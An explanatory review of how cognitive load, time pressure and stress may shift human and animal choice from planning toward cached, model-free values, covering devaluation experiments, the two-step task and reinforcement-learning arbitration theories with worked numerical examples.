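# How cognitive load, time pressure and stress shift control toward cached values

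## What are cached values, and how do they differ from planning?

A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action or situation is. A person, animal or computer program learns it from past outcomes and can then act on it without working out the consequences again. Planning means choosing by working out what each action would lead to, using a model of the situation (some knowledge of what leads to what). A commuter who takes the usual road because it has usually gone well is acting on a cached value. If the commuter hears that the road is closed and works out which other road would be quickest, they are planning.

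Looking up a stored value is fast and takes little effort, but the value goes out of date when circumstances change. Planning can account for a change immediately, but it needs time and working memory, the limited store that holds and manipulates information over seconds. This is the basis for the claim that a second task, a deadline or stress shifts control of behaviour toward cached values by leaving less capacity for planning. To test this claim, researchers must first distinguish the use of cached values from planning, which is difficult because both usually lead to the same action in a stable world.

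### The outcome devaluation test

The standard method is to make a reward unwanted and then see whether the action that earned it continues. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then taught half the rats an aversion to the lever food and the other half an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the lever food was sucrose pellets and the aversion came from injecting lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less.

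The lever delivered no food in the final test (psychologists call this testing in extinction), so the rats could not discover during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are bad. A general effect of having been ill cannot explain the difference, because every rat had acquired an aversion to some food and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

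Behaviour that follows the current worth of its outcome in this way is *goal-directed*. Behaviour that a stimulus triggers whatever the outcome is now worth is *habitual*. Rats show both, depending largely on practice. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv (2024) describe how rats press less for a devalued food after short training of about four daily sessions, but keep pressing for it after extensive training of about fifteen. Extensively trained rats become sensitive to devaluation again if they have lesions of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, while moderately trained rats lose their sensitivity if they have lesions of the prelimbic cortex, near the front. These results are good evidence for two processes, each able to control behaviour when the other fails, rather than a single process that becomes less precise with repetition.

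Eating a food until full can devalue it, just as illness can. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), the experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on either the flavour they had been working for or a different one, then counted lever presses. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating their fill of the earned flavour. The shift toward habit with long practice has been much harder to reproduce in people, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) note in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

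### How experience becomes a stored value

The devaluation test describes behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. The most widely used account of that mechanism comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that habits come from "caching", which means storing, for an action or a situation, a single number that summarises its long-run future value. This kind of learning is called *model-free* because it uses no model of what leads to what.

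The simplest version is one line:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of an action, r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the *reward prediction error*, the amount by which the outcome was better or worse than the stored value. Each experience moves Q a fraction α of the way toward r. With α = 0.2, a starting value of 0 and a reward of 1 each time, Q rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and reaches about 0.99 after twenty rewards.

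Often the reward comes only after several actions. A rat that presses a lever gets nothing from the press itself; it has to go to the food tray and eat. The multi-step form of the rule deals with this by counting the value of the next action as part of the return on the present one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the current situation (the *state*), a is the action taken there, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Going to the tray acquires value first, because food follows it directly. The lever press then acquires value from the tray visit, even though food never arrives at the moment of pressing. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes a fuller version with one more number, λ, which passes some of the error at the final step directly to the earlier action, so value does not have to move back one step at a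 time.

### Why a cached value outlasts its outcome

Planning, or *model-based* control in the language of reinforcement learning, stores different things: the probability that each action leads to each state, and the current worth of each state. It puts them together when the time comes to choose. Looking one step ahead, the value of an action is

Q(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) × V(s′)

where P(s′ | a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a, V(s′) is what that state is worth now, and the sum runs over all the states that could follow.

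Suppose a lever delivers a pellet nine times in ten, and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. The planned value of pressing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. After long training, the cached value also settles near 0.9, because that is the average reward. The rat then learns, away from the lever, that pellets make it ill, and their worth falls to 0. Before the rat touches the lever again, the planned value drops to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, while the cached value stays near 0.9.

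The cached value of pressing falls only if the rat keeps pressing. With α = 0.2, each press that brings nothing the rat wants removes a fifth of the remaining value, so the value falls to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.46, and is still about 0.1 after ten presses. In an extinction test, the value falls in the same way for rats whose food was not devalued, because neither group receives any food. Caching therefore predicts no difference between the two groups, while planning predicts a difference from the first press.

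Drummond and Niv explain that a cached value is a sum of expected future rewards, stored without its breakdown into parts. A rat with only cached values therefore couldn't correct them by subtracting one part. Similarly, a commuter can change a plan immediately on hearing that a road is closed, but a cached preference for that road has no separate entry for the closed stretch.

A planned value drops only after the outcome's new worth has entered the model, and the animal may need a further experience to learn that worth. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which rats fell ill after earning sucrose and cut their lever pressing only if they had since tasted the sucrose again, although the psychologist Robert Rescorla found a reduction without a second taste. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore be acting out of habit or planning with an old estimate of how good sucrose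 is.

Philosophers distinguish between *final value*, which a thing has for an agent who wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value*, which it has for an agent who wants it for what it leads to. For the hungry rat, eating the pellet has final value and pressing the lever has only instrumental value. A planner updates the value of the means when the value of the end changes, but a cached value for the means can stay high after the end has lost its appeal. Daw, Niv and Dayan point to a finding that animals can learn a new response to obtain a stimulus even after the reward that went with it has been devalued, which suggests that the stimulus had a stored value of its own.

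### The two-step task

A devaluation test measures behavior after a single change. To track the balance between caching and planning over many choices, most studies of people use a laboratory game that Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. Later versions often use a space travel theme, and the game is easiest to describe that way.

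The player first chooses between two spaceships. Spaceship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the green planet 30% of the time. Spaceship B does the opposite. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens, each of which may give a reward. The flight probabilities never change, but each alien's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning. In the original study, seventeen people played 201 rounds, with two seconds for each choice. They knew that each first choice led mainly to one of the second-stage states, but had to find out which.

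The two strategies lead to different choices after an uncommon flight ends in a reward. Suppose the player picks spaceship A, lands on the green planet against the odds, and gets a reward. Model-free learning credits the action that came before the reward, so the player should pick A again. A planner should switch to spaceship B, because the reward came from an alien on the green planet and B is more likely to go there. After a common flight that ends in a reward, both strategies lead the player to repeat the choice.

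Real choices are noisy and mix the two strategies, so researchers fit a formula to the whole sequence:

Q(net) = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The *planning weight* w runs from 0, where only cached values count, to 1, where only planning does. A second formula, softmax, turns the net values into probabilities, so the better option is chosen more often but not always.

An invented case shows what to expect. Let every value start at 0.5, set the learning rate to 0.4, and let the final reward count fully toward the first choice (λ = 1). After one rewarded round, the alien that paid is worth 0.7, and so is the cached value of spaceship A, whichever planet it reached. If the reward came on green, the planned value of A is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and that of B is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. With a typical amount of noise (a softmax setting of 5), the chances of choosing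 A again are these:

| Strategy | After a rewarded common flight | After a rewarded rare flight |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values only (w = 0) | 73% | 73% |
| Planning only (w = 1) | 60% | 40% |
| Mixture (w = 0.39) | 68% | 61% |

The mixed player still repeats A more than half the time after the rare flight. In this example, switching becomes the more likely response only when w exceeds about 0.71. The evidence for planning is therefore the difference between the two columns, not just whether people switch.

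The 0.39 in the table is the median weight that Daw and colleagues estimated, with the middle half of their participants between 0.29 and 0.59. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as caching predicts, and the effect also depended on whether the flight had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Estimates differ between samples, and *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), a study of people with alcohol use disorder, found a mean of 0.63. The game also differs between studies. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) used flights that went as expected 80% of the time, and aliens that could take points away as well as give them. A weight of 0.4 in one laboratory and 0.6 in another is therefore weak evidence of which group plans more.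 Comparisons within one study, such as between the same people with and without a second task, are much safer.

A lower w can mean weaker planning or a stronger pull from cached values, because w is a relative share. It also doesn't measure how well someone plays. In simulations by Kool and colleagues, players with a higher w earned no more on the original version of the game. The planning that w measures is also modest. The model-based calculation looks one flight ahead and then relies on learned values for the aliens, which are updated by the simple rule given earlier. Drummond and Niv compare this to chess players looking a few moves ahead and judging the resulting position by experience.

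### Habitual is not quite the same as model-free

A habit in the older psychological sense is a link from a stimulus to a response and includes no value, so it differs from model-free learning. Much of the literature still treats measures of the two as interchangeable. Daw, Niv and Dayan identified habitual behaviour with model-free learning because neither adjusts to a change in an outcome's worth without new experience. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) argues that reward drives model-free learning throughout, and that such learning therefore misses the independence from outcomes that distinguishes habits.

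Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested the connection directly in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. Ninety people recruited online played two interleaved versions of the two-step task, one for gold coins and one for silver. The experimenters then announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so any more coins of that kind would be worth nothing. Every choice still cost a cent. People who had shown more model-based learning were better at holding back from choices that could only earn worthless coins (p = .003). How much model-free learning they had shown made no detectable difference (p = .945).

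A lack of planning predicted who kept responding. The model-free measure should also have predicted this if habits were simply strong cached values, but it did not. This matters for claims about scarce resources because a person under pressure might fail a devaluation test without having acquired, or come to rely on, any stronger stored value. Using a result from one kind of test to support a conclusion about the other therefore requires an extra argument.

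### A second task, a deadline and stress

"Scarce resources" covers three conditions: cognitive load, time pressure and stress. A second task, such as remembering digits while playing the two-step game, occupies working memory but does not necessarily shorten the time for each choice. A deadline leaves working memory free but limits the time to use it, and Kool and colleagues note that planning may then be too slow to be useful. Stress is a physical and mental state, which researchers often induce by having people hold a hand in ice-cold water. It adds nothing to remember and does not reduce the time available, and it can outlast the event that caused it.

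Drummond and Niv suggest that stress and a second task both reduce the capacity for computation, which makes planned values noisier and shifts control to cached ones. That may be right, but stress could also change how much people want the reward or how fast they learn, which is less likely when the second task is remembering a string of digits. Evidence about one condition may therefore not apply to another. Experiments also do not always separate these conditions. The original two-step task allowed two seconds for each choice, so a version that keeps that limit and adds a memory task also puts players under a deadline.

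## Why would scarce resources favour cached values?

If planning were instant and always accurate, cached values would have no use. Theories of the shift therefore start from the time and effort planning takes, or from the errors it produces. They are theories of *arbitration*, the process that determines how much a choice depends on cached values and how much on planning. All of them predict more reliance on cached values when planning becomes harder. They give different reasons for this, so they make different predictions about what happens when rewards rise, practice continues or time becomes more valuable.

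### Control by the less uncertain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain works out both a cached and a planned value for each action, estimates how uncertain each one is, and acts on the less uncertain value. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true average reward, which is different from variability in the reward. If a lever delivers a reward at random half the time, an animal that knows this probability is certain of the lever's value.

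Cached values are uncertain because they are slow to learn. Learning about a reward spreads back one action at a time, and old experience becomes less relevant as the world changes. Planning makes better use of limited experience, since learning about one step immediately changes the planned value of every action that leads to it. But searching through many possible futures takes a lot of computation, and a brain that explores only some of them gets an approximate answer. Daw, Niv and Dayan modelled this inaccuracy as computational noise that accumulates with each step of the search.

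In the simulations, planning gave more certain estimates than caching early in training. After long training, caching took over the lever press but not the visit to the food tray, which is one step closer to the food and so needs one less step of search. Caching also did not take over when two actions earned two different foods, because the same amount of experience was then spread over more actions. Rats show both exceptions, although the evidence about the food tray is weaker.

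A second task could shift control to cached values by making planning noisier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action's cached value has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1.0. The planned value has a variance of 0.2 from gaps in the model plus 0.3 from each of two search steps, for a total of 0.8. This is lower, so planning controls the choice. If a second task raises the variance to 0.5 per step, the planned value's total becomes 1.2 and the cached value, still at 1.0, takes over. Daw, Niv and Dayan predicted that strenuous cognitive demands would discourage search. A deadline should have the same effect if it forces the search to skip branches, and so should stress if it makes the search less accurate.

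Choices get faster with practice, which the theory does not explain. Rats learning a maze pause at a junction and look back and forth between the arms, but they do this much less after long training. Under the theory, as Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) point out in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, both systems calculate their values on every occasion, so practised choices should take as long as new ones.

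### When is planning worth the time?

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray proposed a rule that puts a price on time. An animal should plan only if

value of better information > average reward rate × planning time

The right-hand side is the reward the animal could have earned by acting quickly on its cached values instead. The left-hand side is how much its choice would improve, on average, if it knew the true values. Knowing them helps only when it changes the choice, either because an action that looked inferior is the best or because the apparent best is worse than another. The animal can estimate this improvement using only its cached values and a stored measure of how uncertain they are.

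Take two actions with cached values of 5.0 and 4.5. Each value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Without planning, the animal chooses the action valued at 5.0. The true difference between the two has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so there is a 36% chance that the other action is really better. When it is better, it is better by 0.96 on average. Learning both values exactly is therefore worth about 0.36 × 0.96, or 0.35. The general formula is

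gain = s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

where d is the difference between the two cached values, s is the standard deviation of that difference, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point.

If planning takes 2 seconds and the animal usually earns 0.10 per second, planning costs 0.20 and is worth doing. Each of the following changes, made on its own, reverses the result:

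| Situation | Gain from planning | Cost of planning | Worth planning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.35 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Dearer time: 0.25 per second | 0.35 | 0.50 | No |
| Load: planning takes 4 seconds | 0.35 | 0.40 | No |
| Practice: each standard deviation falls to 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |

The published rule applies to one action at a time. Learning one of the two values is worth 0.20. If the 2 seconds divide evenly between the actions, evaluating each takes 1 second, which forgoes 0.10 in reward at the lower reward rate and 0.25 at the higher one, so evaluation is still worthwhile only at the lower rate.

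In this example, a second task makes planning less worthwhile by slowing it down. It might also make the planned values less accurate and so reduce the gain from planning, but the rule ignores this effect because it assumes that planning gives exact values. The researchers who proposed the rule suggest that limits on working memory and the energy planning uses may be further reasons to rely on habit.

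The rule has no term for a deadline, but a deadline can make time more valuable. Suppose a late answer earns nothing. Planning earns an average of 5.35 when it finishes in time, compared with 5.0 for acting on the cached values, so planning loses its advantage if the chance of being late is above about 6.5%, even if the time spent has no other downside. If planning cannot finish before the deadline, it has no benefit.

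Stress should favour cached values if it slows planning, but it should favour planning if it makes an animal expect less reward from its surroundings, because the animal then gives up less reward for each second it spends thinking. An environment that offers less reward should also favour planning, as long as the choice at hand matters as much as before. A shortage of time or working memory should instead favour cached values.

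People seem able to track the average reward rate. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool had people sail between islands and collect coins from treasure chests. Each harvest during a stay yielded fewer coins than the last, and the chest refilled once the player left. People's decisions to leave broadly followed a standard foraging rule, which is to move on when the next reward would fall below the environment's average. They also took into account the rewards available on other islands. These results support the idea that people value their time by the average reward rate, but not that they use this value to decide whether to plan.

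When Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray simulated their rule, agents that had earned 40 rewards before the food lost its value changed their behaviour at once, while agents that had earned 240 kept pressing the lever. The well-trained agents had stopped planning after about 100 rewards. They started planning again later in the extinction test, for two reasons. No food was arriving, so the average reward rate fell toward zero and time spent planning meant giving up less reward. The cached values of the two available actions also moved closer together, which made better information more useful for choosing between them.

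A clearer way to separate this theory from the uncertainty theory is to give an animal extended training on two levers that are always available together and deliver foods it values very differently. Under this theory, the choice should become habitual, because rough estimates of the two values are enough to pick the better lever. Under the uncertainty theory, it should stay goal-directed, because the value of one action doesn't affect how certain the animal is about the value of the other. In 2011, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray knew of no experiment that had tested this.

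The assumption that planning gives exact values is least plausible at the start of a new task. The cached values are then very uncertain, so the rule favours planning. But the animal has no useful model to plan with yet, and would do better to try things out.

### Effort, benefit and higher stakes

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) proposed that people compare how much reward each strategy brings in the current task, after subtracting a penalty for the mental effort of planning. Other experiments support the idea of such a penalty, since people who can choose between tasks tend to avoid those that demand more mental control, and paying them makes them less reluctant. On this account, a second task makes planning take more effort because it competes for the same limited capacity. A deadline reduces the benefit of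 planning if planning often fails to finish in time, and stress could either increase the effort or reduce the benefit.

The theory also implies that people should plan more when more money is at stake, but only where planning earns more than caching. The uncertainty theory implies no such effect, because multiplying every reward by five does not change which system's value estimates are more certain.

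Planning earns nothing extra in the original two-step task, so the experimenters also used a version in which planning increases rewards. Each round begins in one of two places, each with two spaceships that always fly to the same planets. A planner who finds a good reward after starting in one place can use that knowledge when starting in the other, while a player with only cached values has to learn about each spaceship separately. In earlier studies, people who planned more earned more in this version (r = 0.55) but not reliably more in the original (r = 0.10). In the stakes experiment, a cue at the start of each round showed players whether its rewards would count five times as much.

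Among 98 people who played the version where planning helps, the median planning weight rose from 0.65 on low-stakes rounds to 0.87 on high-stakes rounds (p = .002). Among 100 people who played the original, the median was 0.17 on low-stakes rounds and 0.31 on high-stakes rounds, but the estimates varied widely between people and the change was not reliable (p = .63). The direct comparison between the two experiments gave p = .014. Players of the original still responded to the stakes, choosing the option with the higher estimated value more consistently when the stakes were high. The results suggest that high stakes make people plan more only where planning helps. The effect was modest, though, and the two games differ in several other ways.

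*When models matter* (2026) adds support by showing that people planned more in a later test if they had trained with more switches between starting places, which made planning more useful. However, in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, 55 people showed the usual tendency to act when they might win something and hold back when they might lose. Higher stakes slowed their responses but did not help them overcome this tendency.

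Kool, Cushman and Gershman argue in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the time-cost rule cannot readily explain the result of the stakes experiment, because the rule depends on how uncertain the cached values are. The worked example suggests a partial reply. If a cue multiplies both the cached values and their errors by five, the gain from planning rises from 0.35 to 1.75. The average reward rate reflects many rounds, so one high-stakes round barely changes it. The cost of planning therefore stays near 0.50, and planning becomes worthwhile. If rewards were five times as large in every round, the average reward rate would rise too, the cost would be 2.50, and planning would still not be worthwhile.

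This reply works only if a cue can rescale cached values immediately, and Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray acknowledge that their arbitration rule does not respond to changes a person has only heard about. The reply also implies a stakes effect in the original game, where the experiment found none, because the rule assumes that planning gives exact answers. The stakes experiment is therefore better evidence that people learn where planning is worthwhile than that they weigh the information gained by planning against the value of the time it takes.

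Any cost-benefit theory also faces a regress, because deciding whether to plan is itself a calculation, and a demanding one would use up the resources it was meant to save. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray answer that their rule needs only a short formula and quantities the animal has already stored. Kool, Cushman and Gershman suggest instead that people learn from experience how rewarding each strategy is after accounting for effort, and store the result. Arbitration would then itself depend on a kind of cached value, which could go out of date. Someone who had learned that planning was worth the effort might keep planning for a while after a new deadline meant it no longer was.

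### Planning a few steps and then using cached values

An animal does not have to choose between full planning and none. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people plan a limited number of steps ahead and use cached values for everything after that, much as game-playing programs do. With k steps of planning, the value of an action along one possible path is

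Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × Q(cached)(s′, a′)

The r terms are the rewards the person foresees over the next k steps, s′ is the state where planning stops, and a′ is the action with the highest cached value there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Where chance affects what happens, the planner averages over the possible paths. When k is 0, the value is purely cached, and as k grows, it approaches the value that full planning would give.

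If the rat whose pellets have lost their worth plans two steps ahead, it foresees pressing the lever, going to the tray and getting a pellet worth 0, so it has no reason to press. If it plans only one step ahead, it foresees that pressing will put food in the tray, then adds the cached value of going to the tray, which is still about 0.9. It therefore presses the lever, as a rat with no planning would. So a rat can fail a devaluation test even if it does some planning, as long as the change lies beyond the point where the planning stops.

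On this theory, load, deadlines and stress should all reduce the number of steps people plan ahead. People would still respond to changes in the near future but miss those further away. In the uncertainty theory, by contrast, one system or the other supplies the whole value of an action.

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which two choices led to one of four end states, only one of which held a reward at any time. Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response and another fifteen had 700 milliseconds. After a win, a full planner heads for the end state that held the reward. A one-step planner heads for the middle state that came before it, even if the final move from there was an unlikely one. A player with only cached values repeats the same first choice. In both groups, a mixture of full and one-step planning explained the first choices best, with no contribution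 from purely cached values. The group with less time relied more on one-step planning (p < .01).

This fits the theory well, but the groups were small. Extra practice could also have made cached values more influential in the hurried group, which played 500 rounds while the other group played 350. The formula doesn't specify how to choose the number of steps. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) extended it in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* to cover which branches to explore and when to stop.

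### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that pressure "shifts control to cached values" can mean three things. People may still try to plan but arrive at less accurate values. They may plan less often or less deeply, even though they could plan as well as before. Or cached values may influence their choices more strongly even though planning has not changed.

The planning weight w is a relative share, so it cannot distinguish a weaker influence of planned values from a stronger influence of cached values. Suppose planned values influence choice with a strength of 2 and cached values with a strength of 3. Then w is 2/5, or 0.40. If the planned influence halves to 1, w falls to 1/4, or 0.25. If the cached influence doubles to 6 instead, w falls to 2/8, which is also 0.25. However, choices become more random in the first case and more consistent in the second, so researchers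 should estimate the two influences separately.

Even separate estimates of planned and cached influence can mislead if one is harder to measure. In the stakes experiment, higher stakes increased the planned influence and had no detectable effect on the cached one. Kool, Gershman and Cushman then ran the same analysis on 100 sets of simulated choices in which a rise in w had shifted control from caching to planning. The analysis detected the change in planned influence in 99% of the sets, but the change in cached influence in only 9%. Failing to detect a change in cached influence under pressure is therefore weak evidence that it stayed the same, unless the test could have detected a change.

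Distinguishing worse planning from less planning takes other kinds of data, since both reduce the planned influence:

- **Response times.** People who have stopped planning should answer faster, while people who are planning badly should take as long as before, or longer.
- **Incentives.** Higher pay should bring back planning that people were holding back, but not planning that they are unable to do. In the stakes experiment people planned more when it paid more, so on low-stakes rounds they had been planning less than they could.
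- **New problems.** When no cached value is relevant, people have to plan or guess. Poor choices on such problems, from people who can still say what each action leads to, would suggest that planning itself has got worse.

Both claims can be true at once. In the uncertainty theory, noisier planning is the very reason for using it less.

To show that cached values have gained strength, an experiment has to set an old response against a new correct one and count how often people give the old one. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a study by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised matching keys to pictures for about 40 or 4,000 rounds, then had to learn a new key for some of the pictures. When they had to answer quickly, the people with long practice pressed the old key more often. With more than 600 milliseconds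 to respond, the groups did not differ. Practice had strengthened the old response, and the deadline only revealed it. An experiment could show that pressure itself strengthens a cached response only if people gave the old response more often under pressure even when they planned equally well.

*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* used a model of how a decision develops over time to measure separately how a habit affects which response people lean toward before they see the target and how they process the target afterwards. The habit affected both, in ways that depended on whether it agreed with the goal.

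Other tests are designed in a way that makes them better at measuring one kind of control than the other. In the slips-of-action test, people learn which responses earn which outcomes, then have to withhold responses whose outcomes have become worthless. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* argues that the test is probably more sensitive to weak goal-directed control than to strong habits, because people practise too little beforehand to form strong habits.

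## Does a second task push people off planning?

To test whether competing demands on working memory reduce planning, experimenters have added a memory task to a decision game, made the planning itself more complicated, and given people more to learn at once.

### Remembering digits during the two-step task

Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Planning*, had people play the two-step task and, on some rounds, do a numerical Stroop test at the same time. Two digits flashed up at the first choice, one on each side, differing in value and printed size. Players had to remember them through both choices and the outcome. They were then asked either which side had shown the higher digit or which had shown the larger print. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, used the same pair of tasks. They showed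 the digits for only a fifth of a second and printed the higher digit smaller on 85% of rounds, so the two questions usually had opposite answers.

On rounds without digits, players considered whether a reward had followed a common or a rare flight, which is the sign of planning in this game. On rounds with digits, they relied strongly on whether their last choice had been rewarded, and planning had almost no influence, according to Kool and colleagues' review. The drop in planning was statistically significant (p < .05). Tiredness or a poor grasp of the rules cannot easily explain it, because the two kinds of round alternated unpredictably within one session, and either problem would have affected neighbouring rounds alike.

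People's response times also matched the amount of calculation their strategy required. This weakly suggests that they sometimes skipped planning, rather than always planning and getting worse results under load, but a second task can change response times for other reasons.

Earlier work with a different two-stage game had suggested the same. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) reports that Fu and Anderson found in 2008 that people with a second task learned the choice closest to the reward faster than the earlier choice, while people without one learned the earlier choice faster. Simple caching predicts the result with a second task, because learning spreads slowly from the choice closest to the reward back to earlier ones.

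The digits occupied memory throughout the round, so they could have interfered with working out which spaceship to take, remembering what happened on the previous round, or noticing whether the last flight was a rare one. Interference with any of these would weaken the sign of planning.

### Two days of practice

Economides and colleagues asked whether load would still matter once people knew the two-step task well. They trained two groups over three days. One group (22 people in the final analysis) had rounds with digits every day, while the other (23 people) played without digits until day three. The main comparison is between the first group on day one and the second group on day three, when both were new to the digit task but only the first group was new to the two-step task.

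In the people new to the game, load lowered the planning weight w by an average of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). In the invented case with a weight of 0.39, a drop of this size would narrow the gap between the chances of repeating a choice after a common flight and after a rare one from about 7 percentage points to 5. The effect was milder than in the earlier experiment, where planning nearly disappeared. Economides and colleagues used a different design, grouping the loaded rounds in blocks of 64 instead of mixing them with the others.

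Load had no detectable effect on w in the people with two days of practice (p > .05). They answered 83% of the digit questions correctly, about the same as the untrained group's 82%, so they were not ignoring the digits.

A reliable drop in one small group and no reliable drop in another is weaker evidence than a direct test showing that the two drops differ. The experimenters excluded 16 of the 65 people they recruited for scoring below 70% on the digit task on at least one day. This was a sensible way to ensure that everyone was doing both tasks, but the excluded people had the most trouble doing so, and their planning may suffer most.

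The changes within the group that practised with digits are more convincing. Its planning weight rose by 0.32 on loaded rounds between day one and day three, compared with 0.11 on unloaded rounds. Some of the gain on loaded rounds may have come from improvement on the digit task, where accuracy rose to almost 90%. In another training study, practice on the two-step task produced, to quote the title, *no substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*. The two studies are compatible if practice mainly protects planning from interference and does little to increase planning otherwise.

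Practice helps people plan in the two-step task because planners use the map of which spaceship usually goes where, and that map stays constant while the best choice keeps changing. Long practice instead makes rats less sensitive to devaluation, but the value of pressing a lever hardly changes during their training.

Economides and colleagues offer several explanations for how practised players coped with the second task:

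- **More efficient planning.** The brain may do the same calculation with fewer resources, or in regions that the digit task does not need.
- **Easier supporting work.** Recognising the pictures, recalling the last outcome and deciding how fast to learn all take some memory or attention. Practice may free up resources by making these easier.
- **Planning ahead of time.** Players may work out the consequences as soon as they see the outcome, then store the result for the next round.
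- **A shortcut.** A player could learn to give credit to the other spaceship whenever a rare flight pays off. Choices would then look planned without any calculation from a full model of the game.

Planning ahead of time would be hard to distinguish from caching. Suppose a player picks spaceship A, gets a reward on the green planet after a rare flight, and immediately works out that A is now worth 0.56 and B is worth 0.64. At the start of the next round, the player only has to compare these two stored numbers. The experimenter would record a planned choice, even though the player used cached values to make it. The player would also no longer need to remember the reward while the digits were on screen.

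### Updating stored values between choices

Gershman, Markman and Otto tested this possibility with a game that never let people play a complete sequence for money. It had four stages:

1. In 20 unpaid choices, players learned that picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one.
2. In 20 paid choices between A and B, A earned 2 cents and B earned 1 cent.
3. In 30 paid choices made only on the green and blue screens, the best option on green paid 2 cents and the best on blue paid 25.
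4. Players chose between A and B ten more times, without seeing what they earned.

Over both steps, A is worth 2 + 2 = 4 cents and B is worth 1 + 25 = 26 cents. A player who relies on simple caching has no reason to switch to B, because nobody ever chose B and then received the 25 cents in the same sequence. A player who switches must have combined the two pieces of knowledge. The second task was to count high-pitched tones while ignoring low-pitched ones, and the experimenters varied when people had to do it.

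| When players counted tones | Chose B in stage 2 | Chose B in stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 56% |
| During stage 3 | 11% | 41% |
| During stage 3, in a later experiment | 12% | 40% |
| During stage 3, followed by three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
| During stage 4 only | 8% | 48% |
| Never, in the same experiment as the row above | 10% | 46% |

Counting tones during stage 3 reduced the switch to B, although the result only just reached significance. Three minutes of sitting quietly and listening to piano music largely restored the switch. Counting tones during the final choices made no detectable difference. Gershman and colleagues ran two versions of that last test. In one, the data were about four times as likely if load had no effect as if it had an effect, and in the other, about five times as likely.

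They explain the results with Dyna, an algorithm that the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. In Dyna, cached values make every choice, while a model of the environment trains them in between by generating imagined experience. Suppose B has a cached value of 1 cent and the player has learned that the blue screen is worth 25. The player imagines choosing B, and the model supplies the blue screen. With a learning rate of 0.2, the usual update gives

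Q(B) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 25 − 1) = 6

One imagined choice is enough to raise B above the full two-step value of A. The second task would interfere with this rehearsal, and a rest would give time to catch up on it. Gershman and colleagues simulated load by allowing one imagined choice after each round instead of two, which reproduced the general pattern.

Poorer learning about the rewards on the green and blue screens cannot fully explain why counting tones reduced the later switch to B. People who were counting tones did choose the better option on those screens less often, 70% of the time compared with 84%. But in another experiment, where stage 3 had 50 rounds, load still impaired learning about the screens without reducing the switch to B.

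Alternatively, people may have planned during stage 4 itself. Correct planning would not have led them to B, since only the first step paid then, and A paid more. Many people chose B even when the instructions said clearly that second-step choices would not affect their earnings. They may have planned two steps ahead anyway, but then load during those choices should have interfered with their planning. This argument is not conclusive, because comparing 26 cents with 4 is easy and people did it ten times, so someone could have worked out the answer once and remembered it while counting tones.

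Still, the results make it less clear what "falling back on cached values" involves, because those values may already include the results of earlier planning. If so, how well someone chooses under load depends partly on whether they had time to think beforehand, and load can also worsen choices made after it ends by leaving cached values out of date.

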